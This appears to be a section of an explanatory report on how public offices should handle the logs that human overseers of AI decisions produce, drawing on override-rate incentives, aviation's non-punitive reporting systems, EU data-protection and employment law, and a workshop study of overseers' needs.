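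### Aiming for an override rate

A manager who worries about needless overrides might limit them. Team A overrides 300 of 10,000 decisions and catches 60 of the 100 errors. If the manager allows only 100 overrides and the team's ability to tell errors from correct decisions (d′) stays the same, the team will override only the most suspicious cases and catch about 38 errors. If each override costs €20 and each caught error saves €400, the monthly saving after costs falls from €18,000 to €13,200.

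But the log will look better, because the share of overrides that turn out to be right rises from 20% to 38%. The manager may take this as proof that the team has become more skilful. A trainee who studied those overrides would see only glaring errors, and would learn to let through the subtler ones that the team used to catch.

A minimum number of overrides causes the opposite problem. If each overseer has to override 25 decisions a month, someone who has reached 22 by the last afternoon can pick three harmless files and find something to change. She will give plausible reasons, perhaps an old address or a missing middle name. A trainee can't tell these overrides from real ones, and will learn that a missing middle name is a warning sign.

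The office can still calculate override rates to spot changes. If one team's rate halves in a month, somebody should look at its files. Problems arise when overseers' pay or reputation depends on the rate.

### Putting the company first

Employees may favour their employer's interests even if nobody threatens or rewards them. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, studied this. As the EDPS describes it, the researchers ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. They used two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias, and showed AI recommendations to only some of the participants.

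Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. The researchers also held interviews and workshops, and concluded that employees tended to put the company's interests, whether stated or inferred, before fairness.

Suppose a loan officer overrides a fair recommendation because she thinks her bank prefers a different kind of customer, and records "commercial risk" as her reason. Colleagues who share that assumption may confirm her decision on review. A trainee would then learn the bank's prejudice as if it were risk assessment. The bank needs a written standard for a fair decision before anyone reviews such cases, and at least some reviewers should come from outside the bank.

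The experiment suggests that an organisation could remove both fear and bonuses and still have a biased record. It doesn't show that either caused the preference for company interests.

### How aviation protects its records

Flight-data monitoring is one of two records that airlines rely on and that pilots could easily come to fear. After each flight, software searches the recorder's data for events such as an approach that was too fast. Analysts study these events without knowing who was flying. If they need to know why something happened, a gatekeeper, often a pilot trusted by the others, looks up the crew and asks them in confidence. Managers see the trends. EU rules require airlines to run such a programme for aeroplanes of more than 27 tonnes, to make it non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. In the United States the programmes are voluntary, and the Federal Aviation Administration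 (FAA) has committed not to use data from approved programmes to punish people, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

The other record consists of confidential reports from the crews. In the American system, a pilot who has made a mistake sends a report to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the identifying details and returns a dated slip as proof that the pilot reported. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot sent the report within ten days.

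The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 similarly restricts what employers may do to staff because of a report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

The best-known evidence that protecting people who report mistakes increases reporting comes from Denmark. A 2001 law made aviation staff's reports confidential and largely protected the staff from punishment. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and more than 900 in the first year after it. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't all be attributed to protection. But controllers can easily evade a duty to report when nobody else has noticed the mistake, so it seems unlikely that so many would have incriminated themselves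 without protection.

More reports don't show whether flying became safer or more dangerous, but a manager who judged controllers by the number of reported mistakes would have concluded that it became more dangerous.

### Does protection excuse carelessness?

Suppose an overseer approves 300 refusals without reading them, and a family loses its home as a result. If she can avoid punishment by filing a report, the family may reasonably feel that the office cares more about its staff than about them. The threat of punishment may also make some people more careful. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful anyway because they are on the plane, but an overseer of benefit claims bears none of the harm from her mistakes. This is a good reason not to copy the aviation rules unchanged.

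However, protecting a report does not protect everything it describes. The office can still correct the decision, compensate the family, and discipline the overseer if other evidence shows that she knowingly ignored the files. It gives up only the right to use her own account against her, and without protection she might never have provided that account.

Blaming her may also hide other causes. The EDPS argues that singling out one person impedes learning, and that investigators should ask why the system allowed the problem to arise. It cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who compares such people to a car's crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. If the overseer had 40 seconds per file, replacing her would leave the next family in the same danger.

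How much protection an office should offer depends on what it could find out without her help. Its click log already shows that she didn't open the payslips, so it can learn that without promising immunity. But it needs her help to find out whether she was rushed, misunderstood the screen or was afraid to disagree. The office could therefore protect explanations fully and honest mistakes by default, but make exceptions for falsified entries and for people who persistently refuse to check after a warning.

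### Teaching and rating from the same record

A trainer wants overseers to reveal their mistakes, but overseers have a reason to hide them from a manager who rates their work. If the trainer and the manager use the same record, overseers will assume that anything they tell the trainer may reach the manager. They may stop submitting cases to the review meeting, or submit only those they handled well.

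The ordinary log is also a poor basis for rating individuals. Suppose twenty overseers each see 60 wrong outputs a year, and each has a true hit rate of 60%. By luck alone, the best will score about 72% and the worst about 48%. A manager who promoted the best scorer and retrained the worst would be rewarding and punishing luck, even if someone had reviewed every decision to find all the errors.

Still, the office has to know whether its overseers are competent, because claimants depend on them. It can test them separately, with more cases, known answers and rules announced in advance. Airports use their fictional threats partly as a test of competence, and send weak screeners for retraining. An office that uses planted cases this way should tell overseers which ones count towards a rating, or at least in which months they appear. Only the overseer and the trainer should see mistakes in the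 other planted cases.

### Keeping the two apart

A promise not to misuse the log offers little protection if every manager can open it. The office can instead divide the material among different people.

| Material | Who holds it | Overseer's identity | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | Records department | Named | Appeals, audits and court cases |
| Training cases | Trainer | Removed | Courses and review meetings |
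| List linking cases to claims and overseers | Gatekeeper | Named | Asking what happened and adding later outcomes |
| Team statistics | Managers | Not included | Staffing and planning courses |

Even with names removed, colleagues in an office of twenty may recognise a case from its date, its odd phrasing or the fact that only one person handles claims from farmers. The trainer can wait a few months before using a case, rewrite the stated reason and leave out details that don't affect the lesson. If an overseer is still recognisable, the trainer should ask her first and use another case if she objects.

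The gatekeeper should not be the overseers' line manager. In aviation, reports go to NASA partly because it is separate from the people with the power to punish. The records department should also log each time someone opens a named entry, so that staff representatives can check whether managers have been browsing.

Fixed deletion dates limit what a future manager can do with old mistakes. The office could delete overseers' names from the gatekeeper's list after three months, once the trainer has had time to ask questions, but keep the claim numbers longer so that the gatekeeper can add the result of a late appeal. The office must keep the original log for as long as the law or a possible court case requires, so the separation is never complete. A court may be able to order the office to reveal who made a decision, and overseers should know this before they rely on the protection.

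### What European law allows

A log of an overseer's clicks and response times is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Her employer needs a legal basis for collecting it, must tell her what it is for, and may collect and keep only what that purpose requires. Her consent will rarely be enough, since an employee can't easily refuse her employer. An employer that collected the log to train staff can later use it to decide on bonuses only if it shows that the new purpose is compatible with the old one or finds a separate legal basis.

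The GDPR still applies to data in which codes replace names, as long as somebody can reverse the codes. Employers must often assess the risks to staff before starting extensive monitoring. EU countries can add their own workplace rules. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in whether and how employers introduce technical systems that monitor employees.

The European Court of Human Rights set out similar limits in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), about a company that read an employee's messages and dismissed him. It found that the Romanian courts had not protected his privacy properly. It said courts should consider, among other things, whether the employer gave advance notice, how far the monitoring went, what reasons justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. By those criteria, recording whether an overseer opened the payslip is easier to defend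 than filming her screen all day.

The AI Act classes AI used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. If the office bought an AI tool to score its overseers from their logs, that tool could itself need human oversight.

### What overseers ask for

Researchers have rarely asked overseers what would help them do the job well. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with experts in psychology and computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The groups then discussed what they needed and designed a better interface on paper.

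Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to understand their role and responsibilities clearly, to know what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions, to contribute meaningfully to the work, and to communicate with other overseers and with the AI.

The workshops were small, and nobody's job depended on the results, so they provide little evidence of how people behave when they might be punished. Faas and colleagues also drew on the requests and a theory of good work to develop twelve design considerations, but they didn't test in the workshops whether these help overseers catch more errors. Still, the requests fit the problems described above. An adviser who doesn't know whether she may override an algorithm lacks a clear role, and people who fear a bad rating are unlikely to discuss their mistakes with colleagues.

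However, overseers don't always enjoy the work the office needs them to do. Participants liked using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for undeserved points, and making sure that borderline answers got a fair mark, but they also liked concentrating on tests that were easy and pleasant to grade. In the benefits office, overseers who could choose their own files might leave the tedious ones unread, and the log would then contain few careful decisions about those claims. The office could let them choose some of their files and assign the rest at random.
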